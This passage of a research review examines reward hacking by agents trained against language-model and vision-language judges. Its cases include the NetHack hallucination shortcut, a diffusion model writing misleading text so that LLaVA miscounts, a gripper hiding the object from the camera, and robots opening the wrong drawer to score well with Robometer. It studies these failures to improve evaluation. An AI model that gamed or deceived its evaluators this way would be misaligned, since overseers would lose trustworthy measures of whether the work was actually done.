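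The lists of messages suggest a more specific contributing cause, though the paper doesn't draw the connection. The reward model gives a high reward when the game asks whether to eat a corpse. An agent trained on it therefore has an incentive to stand on corpses and press the key for eating, which is the unusual step in the routine. When hallucination ends, the game shows "Everything looks SO boring now", one of the lowest-rated messages on the default list. A judge told that the hero had just recovered from a dangerous condition should have rated it much higher. This mistake probably had little direct effect, because Motif's cut at the median removes such low rewards.

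Once an agent happens to find the shortcut, the weights in the sum strongly favour it. The extrinsic reward is multiplied by 10 and the intrinsic reward by 0.1. One false success therefore adds 500, while the first appearance of a message two standard deviations above average adds 0.2, so it would take 2,500 such messages to match one false success.

Klissarov and colleagues use the term misalignment by composition for cases where two rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour together. This describes what they observed accurately, but the extrinsic reward was hardly aligned on its own. It already contained the flaw, which agents trained on that reward alone were too incompetent to find. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge this in their post, where they describe one of the two separate behaviours as incompetent. Dharna and colleagues offer a simpler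 explanation, that a stronger search finds loopholes that weaker methods miss. On that view, any equally effective source of exploration could have exposed this one. For comparison, Klissarov and colleagues also tried exploration bonuses that use no language model, but agents trained with them made no progress on the task, either honestly or through the loophole.

The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered, so the strength of the search can't be the whole explanation. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. In it, they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for their "obvious effect", told the judge to comment on its uncertainty, and allowed it to choose neither only when it was very uncertain. They relabelled the same pairs with this prompt, then trained a new reward model and new agents. These agents went down the dungeon to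 look for the Oracle, as intended. On the score task, where many styles of play earn points, the two prompts gave about the same results.

The researchers attribute the difference to the prompt changing the judge's preferences, which changes the reward and therefore which behaviour the agent discovers. They didn't trace which messages were responsible. The result comes from one pair of wordings on one task, so it shows that a small change in wording can determine whether the agent exploits the judge or succeeds at the task, but it doesn't show how to write a safer prompt. Testing the second prompt only on the score task would not have revealed the difference.

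Klissarov and colleagues also repaired the detector in a version of the task called oracle-sober, where success counts only if the hero isn't hallucinating. Agents trained with both rewards and the default prompt still solved it, though less often than before. With the intrinsic reward alone, they did only slightly better than the comparison methods. So the same prompt could support the intended solution once the false one no longer counted as success. The repair was easy because the program records whether the hero is hallucinating and because the researchers already knew about the trick. They had found it by watching the agents play, since the success rate didn't reveal it.

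### Does labelling the agent's own play help?

Motif's judge labels only recordings made before training. Those recordings came from agents that had trained on the game score for a billion steps, which assumes that a usable reward already exists. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with a system called ONI. While the agent plays, ONI sends messages from the current games to a language model on a separate machine and uses the labels as they come back.

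The agent doesn't wait for the judge. Across 480 simultaneous games it takes about 30,000 steps a second, far more than the judge can read. Over a run of two billion steps, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the total. ONI gives priority to the newest messages. Zheng and colleagues tested three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

- **Retrieval.** The judge marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the system stores the answer in a table. A helpful message earns 1. An unhelpful or unlabelled one earns 0.
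- **Classification.** A small network learns to predict the same labels, so it can also reward messages that resemble labelled ones.
- **Ranking.** The judge compares pairs of messages, as in Motif.

Classification matched Motif on the score task and on two tasks that involve finding stairs, but did somewhat worse on the oracle task. Without any extrinsic reward, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress, and retrieval did almost as well. Ranking did not significantly outperform classification, perhaps because the agents saw only the early game, where a fairly small set of messages keeps recurring. When the researchers kept only one label in a hundred, retrieval got much worse, but classification still performed well.

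A much cruder reward did nearly as well on these tasks. It measures the similarity between the sum of standard word vectors for the message and the sum for a written goal. But it couldn't distinguish "collect gold but do not kill monsters" from the opposite instruction, and agents trained on the two behaved almost identically. ONI's agents followed whichever goal they were given. High success rates on the standard tasks are therefore weak evidence that a judge understands what it reads.

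ONI can correct one kind of error that agents exploit. If an agent reaches a new kind of message and the reward model extrapolates and rates it too highly, the judge may soon label that message and correct the reward. In Motif, the error would last for the whole run because the reward model stays frozen.

ONI keeps labelling new messages but rarely relabels old ones, so it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. In the retrieval and classification variants, a message that already has a label never goes back to the judge. If the judge marks a worthless question as helpful, that label stays, however often the agent triggers the question. The prompt can also introduce mistakes. ONI's prompt gives "You hear someone counting money" as an example of an extremely helpful message, on the grounds that the player must be close to gold. An agent could earn that reward by waiting on a level where the message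 can appear, although the discount for repeats limits the gain.

The ranking variant does send common messages back to the judge, in new pairs. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates from the pool, the variant failed to learn. They suspect that the judge was then shown too few of the most frequent messages, especially the blank one. But the same model with the same prompt will mostly repeat its first answer when given the same text again. To catch an exploit, relabelling would have to give the judge new information, such as the fact that the agent has asked for a direction forty times without opening a door.

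Another feature of ranking might help by accident. Ranking compares each reward with a running average over the agent's recent experience and sets any reward below that average to zero. If an agent triggered one message constantly, the average would rise towards that message's score, and the agent's reward would shrink. This follows from the formula, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test it.

ONI also does not establish whether online labels prevent the oracle exploit. Zheng and colleagues kept the version of the task in which hallucination counts as success. They acknowledge that earlier agents had exploited it, but report only success rates, so Motif's lead on this task might reflect more hallucination rather than better exploration.

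The basic way of prompting the judge has changed little since Motif. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses an almost identical prompt to compare NetHack messages, including in an online version. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) converts the whole NetHack screen into language, but gives it to the agent, not to a judge. The reward is the change in the game score, so printing a message earns nothing by itself. The agent can presumably still gain points by killing newts on the first level. The score doesn't always reflect progress towards winning, so the paper uses a separate measure of progress for evaluation.

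## What can go wrong when a captioner writes the description?

When an environment prints no messages, a captioner has to write the text the judge reads. In a simulator, the captioner can be a short program that looks up the facts. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) call theirs a language oracle in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*. In a simulated house, it produced captions such as "You can see a bed, two shelves, a book case". A physical kitchen has no stored facts to look up, so a trained model has to write the captions from camera images.

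Captions leave out details on purpose. Tam and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for seeing new images, which could watch television static forever because the pattern never repeats. A person would probably caption the static "a TV with no signal" every time. But a captioner's designer has to decide in advance which details are irrelevant, and even a program with full access to the simulator can omit one that matters, such as how many trees are in view.

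### How ELLM turns captions into rewards

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, built an early system of this kind, called ELLM. They tested it mainly in Crafter, the two-dimensional survival game. At each step:

1. A captioner lists what the agent sees and carries, for example "You see water, grass, cow, and diamond."
2. Codex, an early OpenAI language model, reads the list and suggests goals, such as drinking water, chopping grass or attacking the cow.
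3. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes what happened.
4. A small language model, SentenceBERT, turns this caption and each goal into vectors, and the system compares them.

If $c$ is the caption, $g_1,\dots,g_k$ are the goals, $E$ is the conversion to a vector and $T$ is a threshold, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } m = \max_i \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big)$$

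Codex only proposes goals. A cosine similarity score between two short sentences determines whether the agent has reached one. The cosine is 1 when the sentences' vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent is rewarded for each goal at most once per game.

In the main experiments, the second captioner was a program that named the agent's action, such as "eat cow". The system counted an action as successful if the agent tried it in front of the right object, so an agent could earn a reward for mining stone without a pickaxe, which yields no stone. The program produced this false positive despite having access to the true state, because it was designed to check the attempt instead of the result. Only 1.1% of rewarded goals were infeasible at the time.

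With these captions, agents unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per game. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents with exact, hand-written rewards for sensible goals unlocked about nine.

### Reading a reward confusion matrix

Du and colleagues then replaced the second captioner with a trained one. CLIP encoded the images before and after the action, a small trained network converted the result into a form that the language model GPT-2 could continue from, and GPT-2 wrote the caption. The training data consisted of 847 captions by people and 900 synthetic ones, all full sentences such as "You collected a sapling from the ground." Because the wording varied so much, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

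A reward confusion matrix shows the resulting errors. Each row is an action the agent actually took, each column is a goal, and each cell gives the probability that the action earns the reward for that goal. A perfect system would have 100% on the diagonal, where action and goal match, and 0% everywhere else.

In the row for chopping a tree, the "chop tree" cell is high, as it should be, but the "chop grass" cell is also high. Chopping a tree will therefore probably earn the reward for chopping grass too, which is a false positive. A row can add up to more than 100% because one caption can resemble several goals.

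Chopping grass had a false-negative rate of 100%. In Crafter, chopping grass can yield a sapling, and the people who wrote the training captions had mentioned the sapling instead of the chopping. The similarity score between the two descriptions was too low to count as a match. Across all achievements, the false-negative rate averaged 11%. Du and colleagues call the false-positive rate significant, and found that false positives often occurred between achievements that share a word, such as "wood", "stone" or "collect".

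Each row shows how the system treats one action, while a column shows what an agent pursuing one goal might learn. In the column for "chop grass", chopping grass earns no reward and chopping a tree usually does. An agent pursuing that goal would have a reason to chop trees, which is a wrong-object failure. We can't tell from the matrix whether any agent learned this, because Du and colleagues computed it from recordings of an expert agent trained in another way. Some rows also have very little data. The row for mining iron has only 27 examples, and a sample of that size would miss an error with a 5% rate about a quarter of the time.

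Agents trained with this captioner unlocked fewer achievements than agents trained with perfect captions, but Du and colleagues still judge ELLM to be fairly robust to the errors. I would put less weight on that result than they do, because the experiment still relied on the simulator in two ways. They used the captioner only when the simulator confirmed that an action had succeeded, so a wrong caption could not lead to a reward for a failed action. The simulator also supplied part of the captioner's input, namely changes in the agent's inventory and in the list of nearby objects. The experiment therefore mainly tested what happens when a captioner confuses one success with another.

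### A wrong caption or a wrong match

An incorrect reward can come from a false caption or from a true caption that the system matches to the wrong goal. "You collected a sapling from the ground" accurately describes chopping grass, so the missing reward was a matching error. If the captioner had written "You mined stone" when the agent mined iron, the error would have been in the caption. The confusion matrix records only the action and the reward, so someone has to read the caption to tell the two cases apart.

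The two errors need different repairs. A language model that knows Crafter's rules could work out that a new sapling means the agent chopped some grass, so using one in place of the similarity score might fix that error. But if the caption mentions only stone, no method of comparison can recover the iron it left out.

In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) avoided much of the matching problem by fixing the wording. One of their environments was HomeGrid, a simulated house where a robot follows written instructions. They modified the simulator to label each event in a set format, such as "go to the kitchen", and told the language model to suggest goals in that format.

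| | Crafter captioner (Du and colleagues) | HomeGrid captioner (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training captions | 847 human and 900 synthetic | About 10,000 from the simulator |
| Wording | Varied sentences | Fixed formats |
| Similarity threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reported errors | 11% false negatives on average, frequent false positives | Matrix in shades of colour, described as strong accuracy |

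With fixed wording, a caption and a goal are much less likely to describe the same event in different terms. Goals that share most of their words, such as going to the kitchen and going to the dining room, could still be confused. The colours make it hard to say how often that happened.

HomeGrid also had a problem that more training could not have solved. The robot can open a bin by pressing a pedal, lifting the lid or grasping it, but the original images look the same in all three cases. Liu and colleagues gave the captioner something to describe by adding an icon for each action, which appears in the corner of the image when the robot opens a bin. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a program already tracks whether the bin is open, but a camera in a real kitchen has no such program.

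Liu and colleagues' agent is one step further removed from the true state than ELLM's. It practises inside a learned model of the environment, which predicts the vector of the next caption, and it earns its language-based reward when that prediction is close enough to a goal. The learned model can therefore copy the captioner's mistakes and add its own. Liu and colleagues used trained captioners in all their experiments, so they have no comparison with perfect captions to show how much the captioner's mistakes affected performance.

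### The image generator that wrote its answer

The clearest case of an agent learning to exploit a captioner comes from image generation. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, which makes an image by removing random noise in steps. They treated each step as an action and rewarded the finished image. For one reward, they had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe the image, and used a similarity measure called BERTScore to estimate how much of the prompt the description covered. As in ELLM, the reward depended on comparing two pieces of text.

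This worked well for prompts about animals doing unusual things. The original generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", but after training on many such prompts together, its images matched the prompts much more closely. Nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator may have seen such scenes mostly as cartoons in its original training data, or that simple drawings may be easier for LLaVA to recognise. If the second explanation is right, the generator had learned to make images that are easy to caption.

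The generator learned to exploit the captioner on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. In one example, it drew eight turtles and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them. The lettering influenced LLaVA's count of the animals, so the generator received the reward without drawing the right number. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The error was in the caption, which described eight turtles as six. The comparison with the prompt worked as intended, and a stricter one would have rewarded the image too.

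The spelling fits the idea that training improved the lettering only as much as LLaVA's descriptions required. Writing a rough word was probably also much easier to learn than drawing exactly six turtles, which was hard for image generators of that period.

The evidence is only an observation in an appendix. Black and colleagues don't report how often the lettering appeared or how much training it took, and they explicitly chose not to study the problem. For their examples of successful training, they looked through the saved versions of the model by hand and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate. An image generator also controls every pixel its captioner receives, so it has far more influence over the description than a robot or a game-playing agent would.

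Other models share LLaVA's weakness. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against typographic attacks, traces them from misleading labels that changed CLIP's classifications to more recent attacks on models that generate text. Some of the recent attacks use photographs of physical signs, and others hide instructions in an image to change what the model does. People designed these attacks, whereas Black and colleagues' generator found one because it earned more reward.

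### What later work on image generators found

Research from 2026 confirms that image generators exploit their rewards, but mostly in experiments with other kinds of reward. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with a model of human preferences, an object detector, a vision-language model that checks the image against the prompt, and a combination of the first two. None of these rewards uses a written caption, so the study doesn't show whether the lettering trick would recur.

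In each case, the generator improved on the reward it was trained on and got worse on some other measures. The preference model led to garish, oversaturated colours, and the object detector led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Combining the two rewards helped only partly. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives a similar example: an image from a generator tuned to a newer preference model looks attractive but gets details of the prompt wrong.

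Hong and colleagues also found distorted objects under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards allowed this, they collected 202 pairs of images, one with such a flaw and one without. The best existing reward model preferred the unflawed image 68% of the time, counting a tie as half, and the preference model used in training did so only 53% of the time. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs, so its reward neither encouraged nor discouraged the flaw in those cases.

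*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes the distortions as exploitation, which seems too strong for some of its results. On a separate benchmark that rates realism, the smaller Janus-Pro model's score rose from 0.36 before training to between 0.41 and 0.48 afterwards, depending on the reward. The larger model started at 0.55, according to the paper's supplement, and fell to 0.47 with the preference model and 0.52 with the object detector, but rose slightly with the other two rewards. The garish colours clearly became more common with training, but many of the distortions may be old flaws that the rewards failed to remove.

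Black and colleagues used a form of early stopping, which is still in use, by choosing a version from before the decline. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping halts training before the images collapse but doesn't remove the cause.

### Captions of computer screens

Captioners also help judge software agents, which carry out instructions such as finding the price of a cancelled order on a shopping site. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of judge, both of which receive the instruction and a list of the agent's actions. In the first, a vision-language model looks at the final screenshot directly. In the second, called caption-then-reason, a captioner describes the screenshot and a text-only model uses the description to decide whether the agent succeeded.

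The researchers made the captioner by fine-tuning Qwen-VL-chat, a small open model, on 1,263 screenshots. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, drafted the descriptions, and the researchers removed or corrected those with obvious errors. A separate program read the text on each screen and passed it to the captioner so that it would invent less. The table gives each judge's agreement with hand-written tests on the web tasks and with human verdicts on the Android tasks.

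| Judge | Web tasks | Android tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, from the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Captioner, then GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Captioner, then Mixtral (an open model) | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, from the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |

Using a caption barely changed accuracy with a strong text model but helped a great deal with open models. Part of that gain must come from the fine-tuning, the text-reading program and the addition of Mixtral.

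The web figures are less impressive than they look because the agent completed only about 15% of the tasks. A judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with the tests about 85% of the time, more than any judge in the table, but it would have been useless as a reward.

Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge on the web tasks. They attributed about 10% of the errors to important information missing from the caption, compared with about 5% to GPT-4V misreading the screenshot. The difference could easily be chance, since these percentages represent roughly three errors and one or two errors. They attributed many more errors to faulty reasoning, about 50% for the judges based on GPT-4 or GPT-4V and 70% for Mixtral. Most of the rest came from tasks whose instructions or success criteria were ambiguous.

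Some information may be missing because the researchers didn't show the captioner the instruction. When they did, it was more likely to describe things that would have been relevant to the task but weren't on the screen. Without the instruction, though, nothing in the captioner's input indicates that the verdict will depend on the price of one particular order. A designer has to choose between a captioner that may omit the crucial detail and one that may invent it. Invention is probably worse for a reward, because it produces false positives.

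Pan and colleagues, however, used the judges to decide whether an agent should retry a task, and a preliminary study suggested that false negatives did more harm than false positives. An agent told to repeat a task it had already completed nearly always failed the second time, while an agent wrongly judged successful only missed a chance to retry. But retrying doesn't train the agent, so false positives don't become more common.

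Software can also describe a page without a trained captioner. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares judges of web agents with human experts, records an accessibility tree with each screenshot. The browser generates this text version of the page from the page's code, much as a simulator can generate captions from its state. The tree avoids the mistakes a model makes when interpreting pixels, but it covers only what is on the page, and the page can show an order confirmation even if the agent ordered the wrong item.

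Software agents, like the image generator, can add text to the image being captioned. If an agent types "order cancelled" into a search box, those words appear in the screenshot, and a program that reads the screen will pass them to the captioner. Pan and colleagues don't report anything like this, but their experiments gave agents little opportunity to learn it. The accuracy figures come from agents that had never trained on the judges' scores, and the later training was a single round in which agents imitated steps that a judge had approved.

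## What do agents exploit when the judge sees rendered frames?

Showing the judge rendered frames avoids captioning errors, but each frame shows the scene from only one viewpoint. The judge still has to infer from the pixels how far away things are, whether the task is finished and which object the robot moved. Researchers have observed agents exploiting the judge's mistakes about all three.

### How far away is the object?

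The best-known case is older than vision-language judges. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the preferences of people who watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to fool these people by placing its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

The geometry of a camera explains why the trick works. Put the camera at the origin, looking along the $z$ axis. A point at $(x, y, z)$ then appears in the picture at

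$$\left(\frac{f x}{z},\ \frac{f y}{z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the focal length. If all three coordinates double, the factor of two cancels and the point appears in exactly the same place. So every point on a straight line through the camera lands on the same spot in the picture. Other clues to depth remain, since a gripper twice as far away looks half as big, and it may cast a shadow or pass behind something. But the judge has to notice them.

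In 2025 a student project at Stanford University looked for the same illusion with a vision-language model as the judge. The students trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a red target, using scores from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Before training, they compared these scores with the true distance between the gripper and the target. When the gripper was off to one side, the scores tracked the distance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6 between score and closeness. When it was in front of the target or behind it, the correlation was −0.2, so the scores were useless for judging depth.

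The trained arm lined its gripper up with the target but usually stopped at the wrong depth. In tests with 100 random targets, more than 80% of its final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, but only 7% were close enough to the target to count as successes. The pattern largely disappeared when the students trained the arm with two camera angles, which is good evidence that the single view caused it.

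The arm didn't need a clever strategy to do this. If the reward hardly changes along the line of sight, it barely favors the right depth, and the agent can stop anywhere on the line. This still counts as exploitation, because training made a misleading alignment common that would rarely happen by chance. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from one task, one judge and only a few runs, because each run took about 35 hours.

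### Is the task finished?

A judge may fail to detect whether a nut is on a peg, even when a person could usually see it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Their judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, used without adapting it to the task. At every step it was given the instruction and a few frames from the attempt, and it output 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over five training runs, the learned reward climbed while true success stayed at zero.

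The agent even had help from a policy trained to imitate experts. At each step, it chose between its own action and that policy's, depending on which it expected to earn more reward. Because the reward was faulty, those expectations were wrong too.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tested the judge on expert demonstrations of several tasks. They cut each demonstration into clips that began at the start and ended at different points, some before the task was complete and some after.

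| Task | Finished clips that earned a reward | Unfinished clips that earned a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Fit a square nut onto a square peg | 33.3% | 1.4% |
| Put a can in its container | 100% | 26.1% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% |

On the first task, the judge rewarded 5.3% of unfinished clips and failed to reward 99.4% of finished ones, so it rewarded unfinished clips about nine times as often. By the earlier formula for random errors, the gap in average reward between success and failure is $1-0.053-0.994=-0.047$. Because the gap is negative, finishing the task would slightly lower the expected reward if the judge treated the agent's attempts like these clips.

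The judge's mistakes also followed a pattern. It often answered 1 while the robot was still picking up the nut. An agent rewarded at every step could presumably keep collecting this reward by holding the nut indefinitely.

Gumbsch and colleagues gave rewards at every step to make the exploitation easy to see. In their main experiments, the judge scored each attempt only at the end. Agents trained this way solved some tasks, but much less often than agents trained with a ground-truth reward. The same unadapted judge also gave frequent false positives when a physical robot had to put a lid on a pot.

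Missing frames probably weren't the main cause. On two other simulated tasks, agents did worse when the judge received the whole video instead of five frames. They also did worse when the judge wrote out its reasoning or saw a successful example first. The researchers suspect the model has more trouble with longer inputs, so the problem looks more like the judge misreading its input than receiving an incomplete description.

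### Did the robot move the right object?

A judge can read the depth correctly, see that the robot has finished an action, and still reward the wrong thing. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) reported in *Robometer* that RoboReward, the family of reward models that Lee and colleagues had trained for robots, often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The top score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

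Their own reward model, Robometer, seemed to solve the problem. It has 4 billion parameters and learned from over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and an instruction, it estimates the robot's progress and the probability that it succeeded. On a physical arm, up to 45 minutes of training with RoboReward raised success from 20% to 55%. With Robometer, success reached 85%, and the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object.

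In October 2026 Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on a task where a robot must open the middle drawer and the upper drawer starts partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and didn't complete the task. The initial policy, learned from human demonstrations without reinforcement learning, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

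Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. The researchers tested the trained policy on 512 fixed starting conditions and used the simulator's records to classify the results. As a control, they trained the same policy with the same algorithm on a ground-truth reward, which measured how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
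|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, used as its developers recommend | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success rose with every reward, so anyone tracking only the success rate would have been satisfied with all of them. The small rise in wrong-object failures under the ground-truth reward is within the margin of error. These failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 points in any ground-truth run. Three further runs with each of these two rewards confirmed the difference. Over all eight runs each, Robometer produced 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-object failures.

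These figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. With those attempts included, the share that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the ground-truth reward.

Robometer's scores for the initial policy explain the result. On average, it gave successes 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Most attempts achieved little and scored close to zero. Under the reweighting rule, both successes and wrong-object failures should therefore become more common.

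In a second set of runs, from a different initial policy, the robot mostly learned to open drawers, including the wrong one, and most of the new wrong-object failures replaced ordinary failures rather than successes. Luo and colleagues compared each starting condition before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts changed from ordinary failures to successes, 189 from ordinary failures to wrong-object failures, and only 45 from successes to wrong-object failures.

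The developers' recommended use of Robometer gives the robot an extra incentive to pull the wrong drawer. It penalizes every step and ends the attempt as soon as the success estimate passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. The failures passed it about 60 steps earlier on average, in attempts of 300 steps. Pulling the upper drawer therefore tended to end the attempt with a smaller total penalty.

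### What happens with stronger optimisation?

Success doesn't keep rising. The robot's policy turns random noise into movements, much as Stable Diffusion turns noise into images. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed the policy. With so few options, training could concentrate almost entirely on the patterns that scored best.

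In one of these runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts with Robometer's rewards, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Robometer gave some of its highest scores to attempts that opened the upper drawer. This pattern matches the later stage of the earlier worked example, where false successes replace real ones. With the ground-truth reward, the same selector reached 54 successes.

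Exploitation was common but not universal in the selector experiments. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 that Luo and colleagues ran. The experiments involved either the drawers or a task with cubes, and used either Robometer or LIV, an older model that measures how well a picture fits a sentence. Wrong-object failures increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV.

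### Does the exploit survive on a physical robot?

Luo and colleagues took policies from the simulated drawer task and ran them on a physical arm without further training. They used the initial policy, three policies trained with Robometer and three trained with the ground-truth reward.

| Policy | Attempts | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
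| Trained with ground truth | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two kinds of training differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a margin of roughly 10 either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The gains in success are less certain. The Robometer policies improve on the initial policy by 6.7 points, with a margin of 9.2.

These robots had already learned the exploit in simulation, so the trial shows that the behaviour carries over to real drawers but doesn't directly test whether a robot would learn it from real camera images. It probably would, because when Luo and colleagues had Robometer score videos of the initial policy's physical attempts, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and successes averaged 0.34. Those averages rest on only 10 and 13 attempts respectively, but the average over all 120 attempts was 0.10, so wrong-object failures scored far higher than a typical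 attempt.

### Does the reward model use the name of the object?

The frames clearly show which drawer has opened, so the camera isn't the cause of the problem here. To test how Robometer uses the instruction, Luo and colleagues replaced the instruction in 3,584 recorded attempts and left the frames unchanged.

| Instruction | Average score if the robot opened the middle drawer | Average score if it opened only the upper drawer |
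|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The scores drop sharply when the instruction is about a cup, so Robometer uses the instruction to check the kind of task. But it doesn't connect "top" and "middle" to particular drawers. When the instruction names the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one score higher than they did before, and higher than attempts that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, giving them 4.91 and 4.83 out of 5.

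Robometer's training data are a likely explanation. To teach the model that good work on the wrong task should get no credit, Liang and colleagues took two videos with different instructions, paired one video with the other's instruction, and set the target progress to zero. They drew these videos from across the whole collection, so the two usually show different actions, and often different rooms and robots. The model can therefore reject the mismatched video without working out which of three drawers an instruction means.

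Luo and colleagues therefore recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. They didn't retrain Robometer to test this, and RoboReward's results give some reason to doubt that it would work. Lee and colleagues had trained RoboReward on videos with rewritten instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could be paired with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. RoboReward had to use the wording to learn to score such examples, but it still confused the drawers.

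Perhaps too few of the rewritten instructions named a neighbouring object of the same kind. The weakness may also come from the underlying model. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are both versions of Qwen3-VL, and earlier studies found that vision-language models often struggle with words for spatial relations. Because they share that model, the two reward models are weaker evidence for a general problem than two unrelated ones would be.

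### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

If exploitation depends on the scores, it should be possible to predict where it will happen. Luo and colleagues tried this with a task in which the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube lies nearby, either blue or a slightly different red.

The initial policy mostly picks a cube by its position, so if the two cubes swap places, the robot tends to go to the same spot and stack the other one. Training can therefore easily change which spot the robot prefers. The table shows Robometer's average scores for completed stacks when the decoy was the similar red. "Upper" and "lower" refer to the two spots' positions in the camera image.

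| Cube on the block | Taken from the upper spot | Taken from the lower spot |
|---|---|---|
| The requested cube | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| The similar red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Taking a cube from the lower spot added at least 0.15 to the score, while taking the correct cube added at most 0.06. Training should therefore teach the robot to take whichever cube is in the lower spot. Luo and colleagues wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it.

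| Requested cube | Decoy | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper spot | Similar red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Lower spot | Similar red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Upper spot | Similar red or blue, mixed in training | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the arrangement where Robometer caused the increase, the ground-truth reward eliminated wrong-object stacks, which shows that the task was learnable.

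The mixed arrangement worked because Robometer can tell red from blue. It gave a blue cube from the lower spot an average score of only 0.17. The robot preferred the same spot whatever the decoy's colour, so the low scores for blue cubes outweighed the high scores for similar red ones, and the robot learned to go to the upper spot, where the requested cube was.

Success reached 88% and 84% in the two arrangements without exploitation. A designer who tested only with the requested cube in the lower spot would have seen every wrong-object stack disappear, and might have concluded that Robometer correctly identified which cube to reward. Swapping the cubes would have shown that much of the score depended on position.

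A decoy that is harmless with one reward model can be exploitable with another. In the selector experiments with LIV, wrong-object stacks increased in all four runs when the decoy was blue and in none when it was the similar red.

### Why did earlier studies see no exploitation?

In 2023 two studies reached much more encouraging conclusions about visual judges. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. Their reward came from CLIP, but they didn't use its similarity score directly. They compared the agent's goal with other goals that were possible in the same environment:

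$$p = \frac{e^{s(o,\,l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(o,\,l')/\tau}}$$

Here $s(o,l)$ is the similarity between the current frame $o$ and the goal $l$, the sum runs over the goal and its alternatives, and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. The agent earned a reward of 1 when $p$ passed a threshold. The ground-truth reward rose with the learned reward, and Baumli and colleagues saw no exploitation within their training budget.

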